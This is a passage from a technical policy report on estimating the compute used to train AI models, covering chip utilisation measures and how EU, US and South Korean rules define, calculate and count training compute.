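Excluding 82 jobs affected by this and a similar error raises the correlation to 0.78. The paper's abstract gives only this higher figure and doesn't mention the exclusion. Removing the jobs is reasonable, since the errors were real, but the researchers found them by examining the jobs where the two values disagreed most. They would have missed errors in jobs where the values happened to agree, so 0.78 may be somewhat too high.

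Agreement was better for large jobs, which matter most for compute thresholds. At every job size from 768 GPUs upwards, the average difference was below five points. Over 711 hours of a training run on 6,144 GB200 GPUs, the two methods agreed to within one point on average. Counters therefore seem accurate enough for a large run, provided the estimator accounts for the repeated work they include.

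### What profilers contribute

Profilers can also time each operation, but they slow the program down, so developers usually run them for a few steps instead of a whole training run. Epoch AI found that profilers worked for the forward pass but mostly gave wrong results once the backward pass was included. Enskat and Wiesner avoided this problem by profiling only the forward pass and multiplying the count by three.

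Two MFU figures may not be comparable even when both come from profilers. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for training and running language models, calculates MFU differently for GPUs and Google's TPUs. For GPUs, it calculates the number of operations from the model's design and divides it by the duration of the step. For TPUs, it takes the number of operations from the profiler's record and divides it by the time the chip spent performing them. Idle time therefore lowers the GPU figure but not the TPU figure.

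### Where the default values come from

Most estimators have none of these measurements and use a conventional value. In its 2022 guide, Epoch AI recommended 30% for large language models and 40% for other networks. It expected language models to do worse because they are too big for one chip's memory and have to send more data over the network. The guide lists the evidence available at the time:

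| Source of the figure | Utilisation | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's tests of image-processing networks on single GPUs | 30–75% | Measured |
| Researchers from Nvidia, Stanford and Microsoft, language models on many GPUs | 43–52% | Measured, in a project that aimed to maximise utilisation |
| Google's language model LaMDA | 56.5% | Reported by the developer |
| GPT-3 and Google's GShard | 25% and 39% | Published by Google researchers and colleagues |
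| OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AI and Compute* | 33% | Assumed |
| A researcher at EleutherAI, language models on A100s | About 40% | Expert judgement |
| A draft report on AI timelines | 10% without much optimisation, 25% with it | Expert judgement |

The 30% default is a rounded judgement based on a few figures, several of which were guesses. It was cautious for language models, since most measured and reported values were higher.

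Epoch AI now describes 30–50% as typical for large distributed training runs. When a developer hasn't reported utilisation, Epoch AI bases its assumption on comparable models from about the same time. The top of the 30–50% range is only 1.7 times the bottom, so an estimate with no other serious uncertainty can still get the Epoch AI database's most reliable grade, which allows uncertainty of a factor of three.

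Erben and colleagues give a wider range for language models, 20–60% MFU. They take it from a 2022 work by Jaime Sevilla and others, and Sevilla also co-wrote their study. Their description of that work's findings matches Epoch AI's guide, so both ranges probably come from much the same evidence. The wider range therefore isn't independent support for Epoch AI's figures.

Utilisation may be rising slowly. Epoch AI's analysis of what drives the growth of training compute found that utilisation increased by a factor of 1.1 per year (90% confidence interval 1.0 to 1.2), which would turn 30% into 44% after four years. But Epoch AI had utilisation estimates for only 22 models and left the trend out of its main results. The trend is a poor basis for updating a default because the interval includes no change.

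### Recent values for pre-training

Several figures published in 2026 are below Epoch AI's range:

| Training | Chips | MFU |
|---|---|---|
| *Beam Model Technical Report*, at steady speed | 6,144 B300s | 21% |
| *Beam Model Technical Report*, average including recovery after restarts | 6,144 B300s | 18% |
| *Mecellem Models*, further pre-training of two small models | Up to 400 H100s | 18.7–20.7% (medians) |
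| Pedersen and colleagues, 608 jobs at one research group | 8 to 5,888 H100s | 25% (average) |

Before their study, Pedersen and colleagues had found an average MFU of about 20% across a collection of Nvidia's own clusters over two weeks, below the 35–50% they regarded as healthy. Only about a fifth of the workloads had MFU data, so the average may not be representative.

Newer chips and model designs probably explain part of the gap. Beam is a mixture-of-experts model, so its chips have to send tokens to one another to reach the right experts. Its B300s also have a much higher peak than older chips, at 2,250 × 10^12 FLOP/s in 16-bit format. At 21% of that peak, each chip performed about 470 × 10^12 operations per second. The same speed on an H100 would be 48% of its peak, which would have counted as excellent.

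Beam's utilisation is lower still when measured over calendar time. Its average MFU was 18% and its goodput was 77%, so the useful work over the 21.9 days was roughly 14% of peak, or about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. An estimator who applied the steady value of 21% to the whole period would get 5.5 × 10^24, about 50% more. Even the higher figure is below the EU's threshold of 10^25. Developers of larger models have more money at stake and may put more effort into raising utilisation, so these values don't show that 30% is too high for the largest runs.

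Utilisation usually falls after the main pre-training stage. In mid-training, an intermediate stage with more specialised data and longer inputs, Beam's median MFU was 13.7% with inputs of up to 32,000 tokens and 7.7% with inputs of up to 512,000. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports a similar drop, from 21% in pre-training to 8% in mid-training. Part of Beam's decline may come from the counting method, which leaves out attention. Attention takes up a growing share of the operations as documents get longer, so the chips' actual utilisation may have been considerably higher than 7.7%.

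### Why reinforcement learning has lower utilisation

In reinforcement learning, the model generates responses to tasks, a stage called rollout. A program or another model then scores the responses, and the training software updates the parameters to make high-scoring ones more likely.

Rollout uses chips inefficiently because a language model writes one token at a time. Each new token requires another forward pass, and the chip has to load the parameters again for each pass. An H100 writing 64 responses at once processes only 64 tokens per load, but it needs about 300 to run at full speed. Loading the parameters would therefore limit it to about 22% of peak. The real value would be lower, because the chip also has to load stored information about the earlier tokens in every response.

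Waiting lowers utilisation further, since some responses take much longer than others. *RollPacker* (2025) examined training on 32 Nvidia H800 GPUs and found that rollout took about 70% of each step. GPU activity peaked near 80%, then fell to zero on GPUs that had finished their responses and were waiting for the rest of the batch. In *History Rhymes* (2025), the first GPU to finish was idle for about 76% of the rollout. When responses could reach 32,000 tokens or more, rollout took over 95% of the training time. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) reports that rollout usually takes 70–80%. All three papers propose ways to speed up rollout, so they may have chosen cases where it was especially slow.

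Beam's developers avoided some of the waiting by letting generation continue while other chips updated the parameters. The median response took about 12 minutes, but in roughly one in five steps, at least one response had taken more than six hours. The developers don't give an MFU for this stage, but they say they repeated the full forward pass to save memory when training on long inputs, which they hadn't needed to do in pre-training. HFU would therefore have been about a third higher than MFU during those updates.

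The available MFU figures for reinforcement learning often cover only part of the work. *Planner-R1* (2025) explains that VERL, a widely used software package, reports MFU for the parameter updates alone. *ThunderSync* (2026) uses a stricter measure that divides the operations in the updates by the full duration of the step, including time spent waiting for responses. But this measure still leaves out the rollout operations and the chips that perform them.

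*U* for the whole cluster is the average of rollout and update utilisation, weighted by the chip time spent on each. If the chips spend 75% of their time on rollout at 10% of peak and 25% on updates at 30%, *U* is 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 30%, or 15%. If the developer reports the 30% from the updates and an estimator applies it to all the chip-hours, the compute estimate will be twice as high as it should be.

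## What reporting rules require of an estimate

The uncertainty in utilisation matters more when a reported figure has to be more accurate. The EU has the most detailed rules on this. In the annex to its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission describes two ways to calculate training compute, sets a margin of error and works through examples. Lawmakers in the United States and South Korea have concentrated on choosing a threshold and have said much less about how to calculate the total.

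### The Commission's method

Providers may use any method, as long as they judge the result accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. The Commission suggests choosing between the two standard formulas according to "what is being estimated". For example, a developer could calculate pre-training compute from its token log and reinforcement learning compute from chip-hours.

The 30% margin applies to the total, so a poor estimate of a small part may be good enough. Suppose pre-training took 8 × 10^24 FLOP, give or take 5%, and reinforcement learning took 2 × 10^24 FLOP, give or take 60%. The errors are at most 0.4 × 10^24 and 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which together are 16% of the total of 10^25 FLOP.

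The Commission counts operations in every number format equally, but a provider using the hardware-based formula still has to know which format the training used. Confusing 8-bit with 16-bit training would put the estimate far outside the margin.

The formula's utilisation term is less clear. The Commission calls it "the average percentage of GPU utilisation", but monitoring tools usually use "GPU utilisation" for the share of time a chip is busy. That figure can be several times too high. Model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) fits the guidelines best, since providers don't have to count calculations that the chips repeat to save memory.

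Providers should also document their method, assumptions and uncertainties. This is the main check on their freedom to choose a method. A provider that wanted a low total could assume 35% utilisation instead of 40% and stay within the margin, but it would have to record that figure and be ready to explain it.

### The Commission's Model B

The Commission demonstrates the hardware-based formula on an image-generating model with one billion parameters, which it calls Model B. According to the model card, training took 200,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100s. The Commission assumes a peak speed of 300 × 10^12 FLOP/s and 50% utilisation:

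200,000 × 3,600 × 300 × 10^12 × 0.5 = 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP

The Commission rounds this figure to 10^23, which is also its threshold for a general-purpose model. Because a model has to exceed the threshold, it qualifies under the unrounded figure but not the rounded one.

The peak speed is also rounded down, and using the A100's full 312 × 10^12 FLOP/s would add 4% to the total. The utilisation matters more. The Commission doesn't explain why it chose 50%, which it also uses for a language model in the same annex and which is at the top of the range that Epoch AI considers typical for large runs. Model B's total would be 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP with 40% utilisation and 6.5 × 10^22 with 30%. The model falls under the threshold if utilisation is below about 46%.

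The Model B estimate assumes that the chips achieved 50% of their peak, so it falls within the Commission's 30% margin only if they actually achieved between 35% and 65%. A developer whose chips averaged 30% would fall outside that margin if it used the same assumption. This matters little in the annex, where the Commission needed only a round number for the threshold, but it would matter more if a provider treated 50% as an officially approved default.

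### What the 30% margin allows

The margin is a percentage of the reported estimate and not of the true value. If *R* is the reported estimate and *T* the true total, the condition is

0.7 × *R* ≤ *T* ≤ 1.3 × *R*

This lets a provider report up to 43% more than the true total (1/0.7), but only up to 23% less (1/1.3). If a model took 10^25 FLOP, any figure from 7.7 × 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^25 would be acceptable.

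The Commission tells providers to compare the estimate itself with the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, without first adding 30% for error. A provider can therefore report 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith for a model that is actually above the threshold.

Uncertainty about utilisation can use up most of the 30% margin for a hardware-based estimate. Suppose a provider knows only that utilisation was between 30% and 50%. If it assumes 40%, the true value could be 10 percentage points higher or lower, which is 25% of the estimate. In the worst case, where the errors add together, that leaves only 5% for errors in the number of chips, the hours and the peak speed. If the errors are independent and combine in quadrature, it leaves about 17%, because √(30² − 25²) is 16.6.

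| Known range of utilisation | Midpoint | Error from utilisation alone | Left for other errors, worst case | Left for other errors, in quadrature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35–45% | 40% | 12.5% | 17.5% | 27% |
| 30–50% | 40% | 25% | 5% | 17% |
| 25–55% | 40% | 37.5% | None | None |
| 20–60% | 40% | 50% | None | None |

The last row is the range that Erben and colleagues give for language models. A provider who knows nothing more specific can't meet the margin with a hardware-based estimate. To meet it, the top of a provider's range can't be more than 1.86 times the bottom (1.3/0.7), even if every other input is exact. The Commission's standard is much stricter than the best grade in Epoch AI's database, which allows an error of a factor of three in either direction.

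The Commission doesn't specify how confident a provider has to be that the error is below 30%. The earlier example of a run on 20,000 H100s had a combined uncertainty of 16%. If that is a standard deviation and the errors follow a bell curve, the provider can be 90% sure of being within 26% of the true value, and 95% sure of being within 31%. The estimate would therefore meet the 30% limit at 90% confidence but narrowly miss it at 95%. The phrase "best judgement" presumably leaves the choice of confidence level to the provider.

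Several of the shortcuts from earlier sections can be checked against the margin. All of them overstate the compute.

| Shortcut | Error, as a share of the reported estimate | Within 30%? |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying calendar days by the utilisation achieved only while training was running (nine of 90 days lost) | 10% | Yes |
| Averaging peak speed and utilisation separately in the example of a mixed cluster | 10% | Yes |
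| Using HFU when the chips repeated the whole forward pass | 25% | Yes |
| Using the 8-bit peak when half the operations were in 16-bit format | 33% | No |
| Applying Beam's steady MFU to its whole pre-training period | 34% | No |
| Using a peak speed that assumes sparsity | 50% | No |

Mistakes that are acceptable separately may not be acceptable together. A provider who used HFU and also ignored the nine lost days would overstate the total by 32.5% of the reported figure. The fourth row is awkward because it follows the cautious rule Erben and colleagues recommend for runs that mix number formats.

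### Notifying the Commission before training

Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10^25 FLOP or of learning that it will, whichever comes first. Because they have to estimate the total in advance, they usually learn this before the model reaches the threshold. A provider may have to notify the Commission as soon as it can reasonably foresee that the model is likely to pass the threshold.

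At that stage, the evidence consists of plans. Suppose a developer has reserved 6,000 H100s for a 60-day training run in 16-bit format:

- The chips could perform at most 3.1 × 10^25 operations in that time.
- At 40% utilisation they would perform 1.2 × 10^25, so the developer should notify the Commission.
- At 30% they would perform 9.2 × 10^24, just below the threshold.

The answer depends on whether utilisation will be above or below 32.5%. The developer's best evidence is probably the utilisation of its previous runs on similar chips, or of a short trial run with the new model.

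For a larger run, the exact utilisation makes little difference. The 20,000 H100s in the earlier example would reach 10^25 FLOP after about 15 days at 40% utilisation, and after less than 20 days at 30%. With 90 days reserved, the developer would know well before training that the model would pass the threshold. If the developer waited until the total reached 10^25 and then took another two weeks to notify the Commission, the notice would arrive almost a month into the run.

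If the first estimate is below the threshold, the provider still has to monitor actual and expected compute during and after training. A simple way is to work out in advance how many chip-hours the threshold represents. For H100s training in 16-bit format, 10^25 FLOP takes 9.4 million chip-hours at 30% utilisation, 7.0 million at 40% and 5.6 million at 50%. A developer that had used 6.5 million chip-hours at 40% in pre-training would be at 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and another 500,000 at the same utilisation would bring it almost exactly to the threshold. Reinforcement learning usually has lower utilisation, so it would take more chip-hours to add the same number of operations.

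In the notification, the provider must give the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and describe how it arrived at the estimate, including any approximations. The margin of error is too wide to justify the second digit, since the actual compute behind an estimate of 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP can be anywhere from 1.6 × 10^25 to 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP.

Accuracy still matters once a model is over the threshold. If a provider argues that its model isn't among the most advanced and therefore poses no systemic risk, the Commission will consider how far the model's compute exceeds 10^25, so an inflated estimate could weaken the provider's case. The Commission also strongly advises these providers to state the number of parameters and training examples. With those, it can calculate the compute from the model's design and compare the result with a hardware-based estimate.

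If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can on its own initiative designate the model as one with systemic risk and impose a fine. Fines under this part of the AI Act can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### What providers have to document

Apart from the notification, providers must keep technical documentation on each model and give it to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisory body for these models, on request. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists computational resources and energy consumption among the items this documentation covers. Providers of some open-source models are exempt, unless the models pose systemic risk.

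The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code for complying with the Act, includes a Model Documentation Form with fields for the amount of computation used in training, the method used to obtain that figure, and how long training took, both in calendar days and in hardware-days for each type of chip. Hardware-days are chip-days, so a completed form gives the product of *N* and *L* directly.

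With this information, the AI Office can rearrange the formula and calculate the utilisation that a provider's figures imply:

*U* = *C* / (*N* × *L* × *H*)

If a provider reports 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and 360,000 H100-days, the implied utilisation is 39% in 16-bit format. If it reported 3 × 10^25 FLOP for the same chip-days, utilisation would have to be 98%, so either the total is wrong or the provider trained in 8-bit format. An implausibly low utilisation would also need explaining, but the chips may have spent most of their time on reinforcement learning.

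This check is useful only if the provider calculated *C* from the model's design. If the provider estimated *C* from hardware, the calculation just returns the utilisation the provider assumed.

### Comparing a modified model with the original

Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* says that a firm that modifies another company's model normally becomes a provider itself only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

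A ratio of two estimates can be much less accurate than either one. Suppose a firm estimates that its modification took 20% as much compute as the original model. If the modification took 30% more compute than estimated and the original model took 30% less, both estimates are within the Commission's margin, but the true ratio is 37%, which is over the limit.

Errors that affect both estimates by the same factor cancel out in their ratio. If both models were trained on the same type of chip in the same number format, and the firm assumes 40% utilisation for both when the true value was 30%, the error doesn't change the ratio. But fine-tuning and pre-training often differ in utilisation, so the errors don't always cancel.

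### Whether the EU rules changed in 2026

The Commission can raise or lower the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. By July 2025, France and Germany had already pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on companies in their own countries. That month, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that the Commission would brief member states on its plans in September.

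In February 2026, an internal document listed a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). Two months later, the Commission had still not committed to changing the threshold, although observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 FLOP in the following months (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026).

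Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* that the same internal document gave low priority to a method for estimating energy consumption. The AI Act allows the Commission to adopt binding methods for measuring both energy and compute. Until it adopts one for compute, providers have only the non-binding annex and their own judgement.

It is unclear whether the European Commission issued new guidelines in 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates them both 28 April and 18 July 2026. However, in May 2026 the web page for the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still showed the original publication date of 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown's July date differs from this only in the year, so it is probably an error. The law firm also gives the same threshold for general-purpose models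 as the 2025 guidelines, 10^23 FLOP.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, mainly to delay rules on high-risk AI systems. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the amendments didn't suspend or postpone the obligations for general-purpose models.

On 24 August, three weeks after gaining its new enforcement powers, the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office now expects providers to have checked whether their models meet the criteria for general-purpose AI and systemic risk. Mätzler's firm represents such providers in the EU and had found the Office's approach very cooperative until then.

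### The AI industry's recommendations

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute agrees with the Commission on the basics. The brief recommends counting all operations equally whatever their precision, leaving out repeated calculations and allowing both hardware-based and architecture-based estimates. It describes the architecture-based method as more precise and often preferable.

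The Forum's hardware-based method multiplies total chip-days by the chip's peak speed and, unlike the Commission's, does not adjust for utilisation. It therefore gives the upper bound described earlier. For Model B, this would be 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP, twice the Commission's estimate.

An upper bound works well for the Forum's purpose of deciding which models need a closer look. Developers then have to make a more careful estimate only for models whose upper bound is above a threshold.

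The EU wouldn't normally accept the upper bound as the final estimate. It would be within 30% of the true total only if the chips had averaged at least 70% of their peak speed, which large training runs don't achieve.

The Forum also proposes a 5% tolerance for simplifications in the calculation, such as leaving out the operations for rescaling a layer's output or for choosing experts in a mixture-of-experts model. Developers could leave out such steps as long as all the simplifications together changed the total by less than 5%. The Commission's 30% margin covers every source of error, including uncertainty about how long the chips ran and how well they performed, so the Forum's 5% isn't a stricter version of it.

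The formula 6 × *P* × *D* ignores attention, so it doesn't always meet the Forum's tolerance. For Llama 3.1 405B, leaving out attention creates a gap of about 6%, so Meta would have to include it under the Forum's standard but could use the short formula under the EU guidelines. Beam's developers could leave attention out of their pre-training total under either standard.

A hardware-based estimate can rarely be accurate to within 5%. At 40% utilisation, a 5% error is only two percentage points, and even on-chip counters can be off by that much.

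The Forum would also require developers to report fewer estimates. If several versions of the same base model pass a threshold, developers would report only the best one in a fixed period, such as six months. It argues that reporting on every version would be very expensive and add little information. The Forum's members would be among the companies reporting, so they stand to benefit from this recommendation, but fine-tuned versions of one model do share most of their training compute.

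### Thresholds without a calculation method in the United States

American rules have mostly specified a number of operations and left developers to work out how to count them.

| Rule | Quantity | Method for calculating it | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP | Two formulas offered, any method allowed | 30% of the reported estimate |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26 operations for a model | None | None |
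| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^20 operations per second for a cluster | Theoretical maximum speed | None |
| Commerce Department proposal (2024) | The same two quantities | Theoretical maximum speed without sparsity, for clusters only | None |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 operations | None | None |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | None | None |

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 applied to computing clusters as well as models. Companies had to report any cluster in a single data centre that had a fast internal network and could theoretically perform 10^20 operations per second for AI training. A cluster running at that speed would reach the order's threshold for models, 10^26 operations, in a million seconds, or 11.6 days. At 40% utilisation it would take 29 days.

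A cluster's capacity is much easier to establish than a model's training compute. The owner multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed and doesn't need to know how long they ran or how efficiently. But the order didn't say which number format to use. In 16-bit format, about 101,000 H100s reach 10^20 operations per second. In 8-bit format, it takes about 51,000, or about 25,000 if the peak speed assumes sparsity.

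The cluster threshold also didn't cover every facility capable of training a model above 10^26 operations. About 32,500 H100s running for 90 days at 40% utilisation can perform that many operations in 16-bit format. Reaching the cluster threshold in the same format takes more than three times as many H100s.

In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed detailed reporting rules to implement the order. Companies would have reported every quarter on large training runs and clusters, including those planned for the next six months. As in the EU, the first report on a model could therefore have relied on planned chips and hours. The proposal excluded sparsity from a cluster's theoretical speed, which removed one possible twofold difference between estimates, but it didn't specify the number format or how to calculate the operations in a training run. The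 department hadn't finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

California's SB 53 covers developers who have started training a model and intend to pass 10^26 operations, or have already passed that number. A developer may therefore need to estimate compute before training ends, but the law doesn't prescribe a method, a utilisation value or a margin of error.

This could lead to disagreement about models near the threshold. Suppose training a model requires 8 × 10^25 operations, but the chips repeat the whole forward pass to save memory, which brings the total to about 1.07 × 10^26. In the EU, the developer could leave out the repeated work. California's definition refers to the quantity of computing power used to train the model, which could plausibly include it. The developer's choice between MFU and HFU would then determine whether California's law applies.

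California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definition. It could also use these recommendations to propose a counting method.

New York's RAISE Act also sets a threshold of 10^26 operations without specifying how to count them. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 added a second condition for most models, a computing cost above $100 million. Developers were to calculate this cost from average published cloud prices at the start of training. Governor Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments to bring it closer to California's law.

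### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Companies must identify and reduce the risks of AI systems whose cumulative training compute reaches a threshold, and must set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. The Act does not say how to calculate compute, and it leaves the threshold to a presidential decree, which sets it at 10^26 FLOP. This is the same threshold as in California and New York, and ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

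## Which chip time counts as training

A compute threshold applies to one model, but a developer's records usually cover a whole cluster. In the months before a release, the cluster also runs small experiments, failed attempts, evaluations and jobs that generate training data. The hardware-based formula converts all these chip-hours into operations in the same way. To separate them, an estimator needs records of each job's chips, hours and purpose.

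Erben and colleagues warn that the hardware-based method works badly when a rule excludes particular techniques from the compute count. If several kinds of work share the same chips, the developer may have to move the excluded work to separate hardware, which can slow communication. They therefore advise regulators not to exclude specific techniques, although their own proposal excludes several.

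### What four texts count

The European Commission's guidelines define training compute differently for two thresholds. Only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters counts towards the threshold of 10^23 FLOP. For the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, providers should generally count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. Generating synthetic data (training material produced by a model) therefore counts towards the higher threshold but apparently not towards the lower one.

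Erben and colleagues propose counting a computation as training if it updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute* is much shorter and doesn't mention synthetic data or teacher models. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, want to count almost everything, because developers could exploit a narrow definition to make a model look cheap. They propose seven principles:

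- Count all the compute and technical costs that went into the final system.
- Exempt open resources that already existed and were free.
- Exempt work done only to reduce risks to society.
- Allow reasonable estimates.
- Require itemised reports that auditors can check.
- Set independent thresholds for cost and compute. Human-written data is expensive but needs no compute, while machine-generated data is the reverse, so a developer could stay under either threshold alone.
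- Update the thresholds and counting standards regularly.

| Item | European Commission, for 10^25 FLOP | Erben and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating non-public synthetic data | Counted, including discarded samples | Left out if other models could reuse the data | Not mentioned | Counted |
| Recomputation to save memory | Left out | No explicit rule, but 6 × *P* × *D* leaves it out | Left out | Counted |
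| Discarded branches and failed experiments | Left out | Left out | Left out | Counted |
| Training a teacher model | Left out | Left out if the teacher is frozen | Not mentioned | Counted |
| Training a reward model | Left out | Left out if the reward model is frozen | Not mentioned | Counted |
| Merged models | All component models counted | Shared parts counted once; sometimes only the largest component | All components counted if developers train the combined model further | Counted, except existing open models |
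| Fine-tuning | Counted | Counted | Not discussed separately | Counted, unless it only reduces risk |
| Evaluations | Left out if purely diagnostic | Left out | Not mentioned | Counted, unless they only reduce risk |

### Synthetic data

Recital 111 of the AI Act includes synthetic data generation in cumulative training compute. The Commission also counts the compute used to generate samples that are later discarded. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to find the best 10.

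Erben and colleagues would not count the compute used to generate synthetic data, though they acknowledge that the recital suggests counting it. They compare generating the data to compiling a dataset, which a developer can store and use for many models. They also object that the compute per sample depends on how many samples the developer rejects, and that an auditor can't easily tell which model wrote a text, or whether a model wrote it.

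The rejection rate is less of a problem when a developer generates its own data, because the chip-hours of the generation job already include the discarded samples. The hardware-based method therefore fits the Commission's rule quite well in this case. Generating data can also take too much compute to ignore. Epoch AI estimates that generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took the equivalent of about 25% of its pre-training compute, though it considers this an extreme case.

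The Commission exempts publicly accessible synthetic data because developers may be unable to distinguish it from other public data. A developer could exploit this exemption by publishing its own synthetic data before training on it. Casper and colleagues suggest that, for open resources in general, regulators could still count anything the developer itself had released recently, for instance within six months before development began.

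### Teacher and reward models

In distillation, a smaller "student" model is trained to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". According to Epoch AI, the early student model DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Counting only the student's chip time can therefore greatly understate the compute needed to produce it.

Casper and colleagues insist on counting the compute used to train the teacher model. They had credited the Commission's draft guidelines with counting it, but the final version excludes it. Erben and colleagues also exclude it, because nobody knows how to convert that compute into a share of the student's abilities. The exclusion matters most when a company never releases the teacher, since regulators may then receive no report on it.

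Research papers also differ in which chip time they count as training. *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026) reports 16.42 GPU-hours for a student with a specially prepared teacher, compared with 18.75 and 36.88 for two other methods. The paper makes clear that these figures exclude the time spent on the teacher's own reinforcement learning and on generating the text used to prepare it.

Erben and colleagues count the compute used to run the teacher when its output is specific to the model in training. The Commission exempts only the teacher's training, so its general rule presumably covers running the teacher. For each token, running the teacher takes two operations per teacher parameter and training the student takes six per student parameter, so running a teacher with more than three times the student's parameters takes more compute than training the student.

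The Commission excludes the training of reward models, which score a model's responses during reinforcement learning. Epoch AI objects that a reward model's quality directly affects what the main model learns, and that developers may generate millions of responses to train one. Erben and colleagues would count the training of an auxiliary model, such as a reward model, only if it and the main model improve each other as they train.

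### Discarded branches, merged models and fine-tuning

Developers often try several versions of a model and abandon most of them. The Forum excludes the abandoned versions because the final model doesn't explicitly include information from them. The Commission also excludes work that helped only through lessons people learnt. Casper and colleagues count such work, since a developer could otherwise omit a large part of a project.

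Excluding abandoned branches makes totals easier to compare, because two developers who train identical models would report the same compute even if one abandoned more branches. But a branch counts as abandoned only if the developer never uses its parameters or outputs. If the developer merges the branch into the final model or trains on text the branch generated, its compute may count.

Merging combines the parameters of several models into one. Suppose a developer builds a mixture-of-experts model from ten separately trained models, each of which took 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Under the Commission's rule, the total is at least 2 × 10^25, twice the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component, or 2 × 10^24, because combining models mostly reuses their existing abilities. They acknowledge that developers could exploit this to hide compute. When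 models are trained on different data and their parameters are then averaged, they would count any shared base model once and add the compute from each model's separate training.

All the texts count ordinary fine-tuning as training, but it can use very little compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning (training on example responses) of Llama 3.1 405B took 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1% of pre-training. A later stage of training for Tülu 405B, a model built on Llama, took only about 5 × 10^20 FLOP. That stage used pairs of better and worse responses, as rated by another AI model.

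Casper and colleagues would exempt fine-tuning that only reduces risk, such as teaching a model to refuse criminal requests, so that developers have no reason to avoid it. Erben and colleagues oppose such exemptions because safety training can also make a model more capable.

The Commission also counts fine-tuning after release. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that anything the original provider does to a model after pre-training counts as part of the same model. A model released at 8 × 10^24 FLOP would therefore exceed the EU's threshold if its provider later used more than 2 × 10^24 FLOP to improve it. The AI Office's draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), would have treated some large modifications by the same company as distinct models.

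### Recomputation

Repeating the whole forward pass to save memory adds 2 operations per parameter per token, so the chips perform 8, of which 6 count under most rules. If a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens this way, the chips perform 8 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations. The total counted under the EU rules is 9.0 × 10^24, just below the threshold of 10^25.

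If counters on H100s showed an average of 40% of the 16-bit peak, this run took about 8.4 million chip-hours. Multiplying those hours by the peak speed and 40% gives 1.2 × 10^25, which the estimator then has to multiply by 6/8. The estimator can instead use the MFU of 30% from the start. Doing both would give 6.8 × 10^24, which is too low.

Developers can also repeat only part of the forward pass. If they repeat a fraction *r*, the correction factor is 6 / (6 + 2*r*), so repeating half the pass gives 6/7. The correction applies only to jobs that include a backward pass, so text generation doesn't need it.

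The Forum argues that recomputation only replaces results that the chips could have stored, and so doesn't make the model more capable. Casper and colleagues see leaving it out as another way to shrink the total. The Forum's argument is stronger, because counting recomputation could give two developers different totals for identical models just because one had less memory. Repeating the forward pass once also adds at most a third to the compute, whereas an uncounted teacher model could have taken many times the student's compute.

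### Correcting a chip-hour total

With job records, an estimator can correct a cluster's total in four steps:

1. Divide the chip-hours among the jobs, and list idle time separately.
2. Subtract idle time and the jobs that the rule excludes.
3. Convert each remaining job to operations using its own utilisation, without recomputation.
4. Add counted work done on other people's hardware.

Suppose a developer paid for 10 million H100-hours and trained in 16-bit format. Under the EU rule, the first three steps might look like this:

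| Use of the cluster | Chip-hours (millions) | Counted? | Utilisation | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 5.0 | Yes | 40% | 7.1 × 10^24 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.8 | Yes | 15% | 4.3 × 10^23 |
| Generating private synthetic data | 0.5 | Yes | 10% | 1.8 × 10^23 |
| Exploratory experiments | 1.5 | No | | |
| Abandoned training run | 0.9 | No | | |
| Evaluations | 0.3 | No | | |
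| Training a reward model | 0.2 | No | | |
| Idle time | 0.8 | No | | |
| Total | 10.0 | | | 7.7 × 10^24 |

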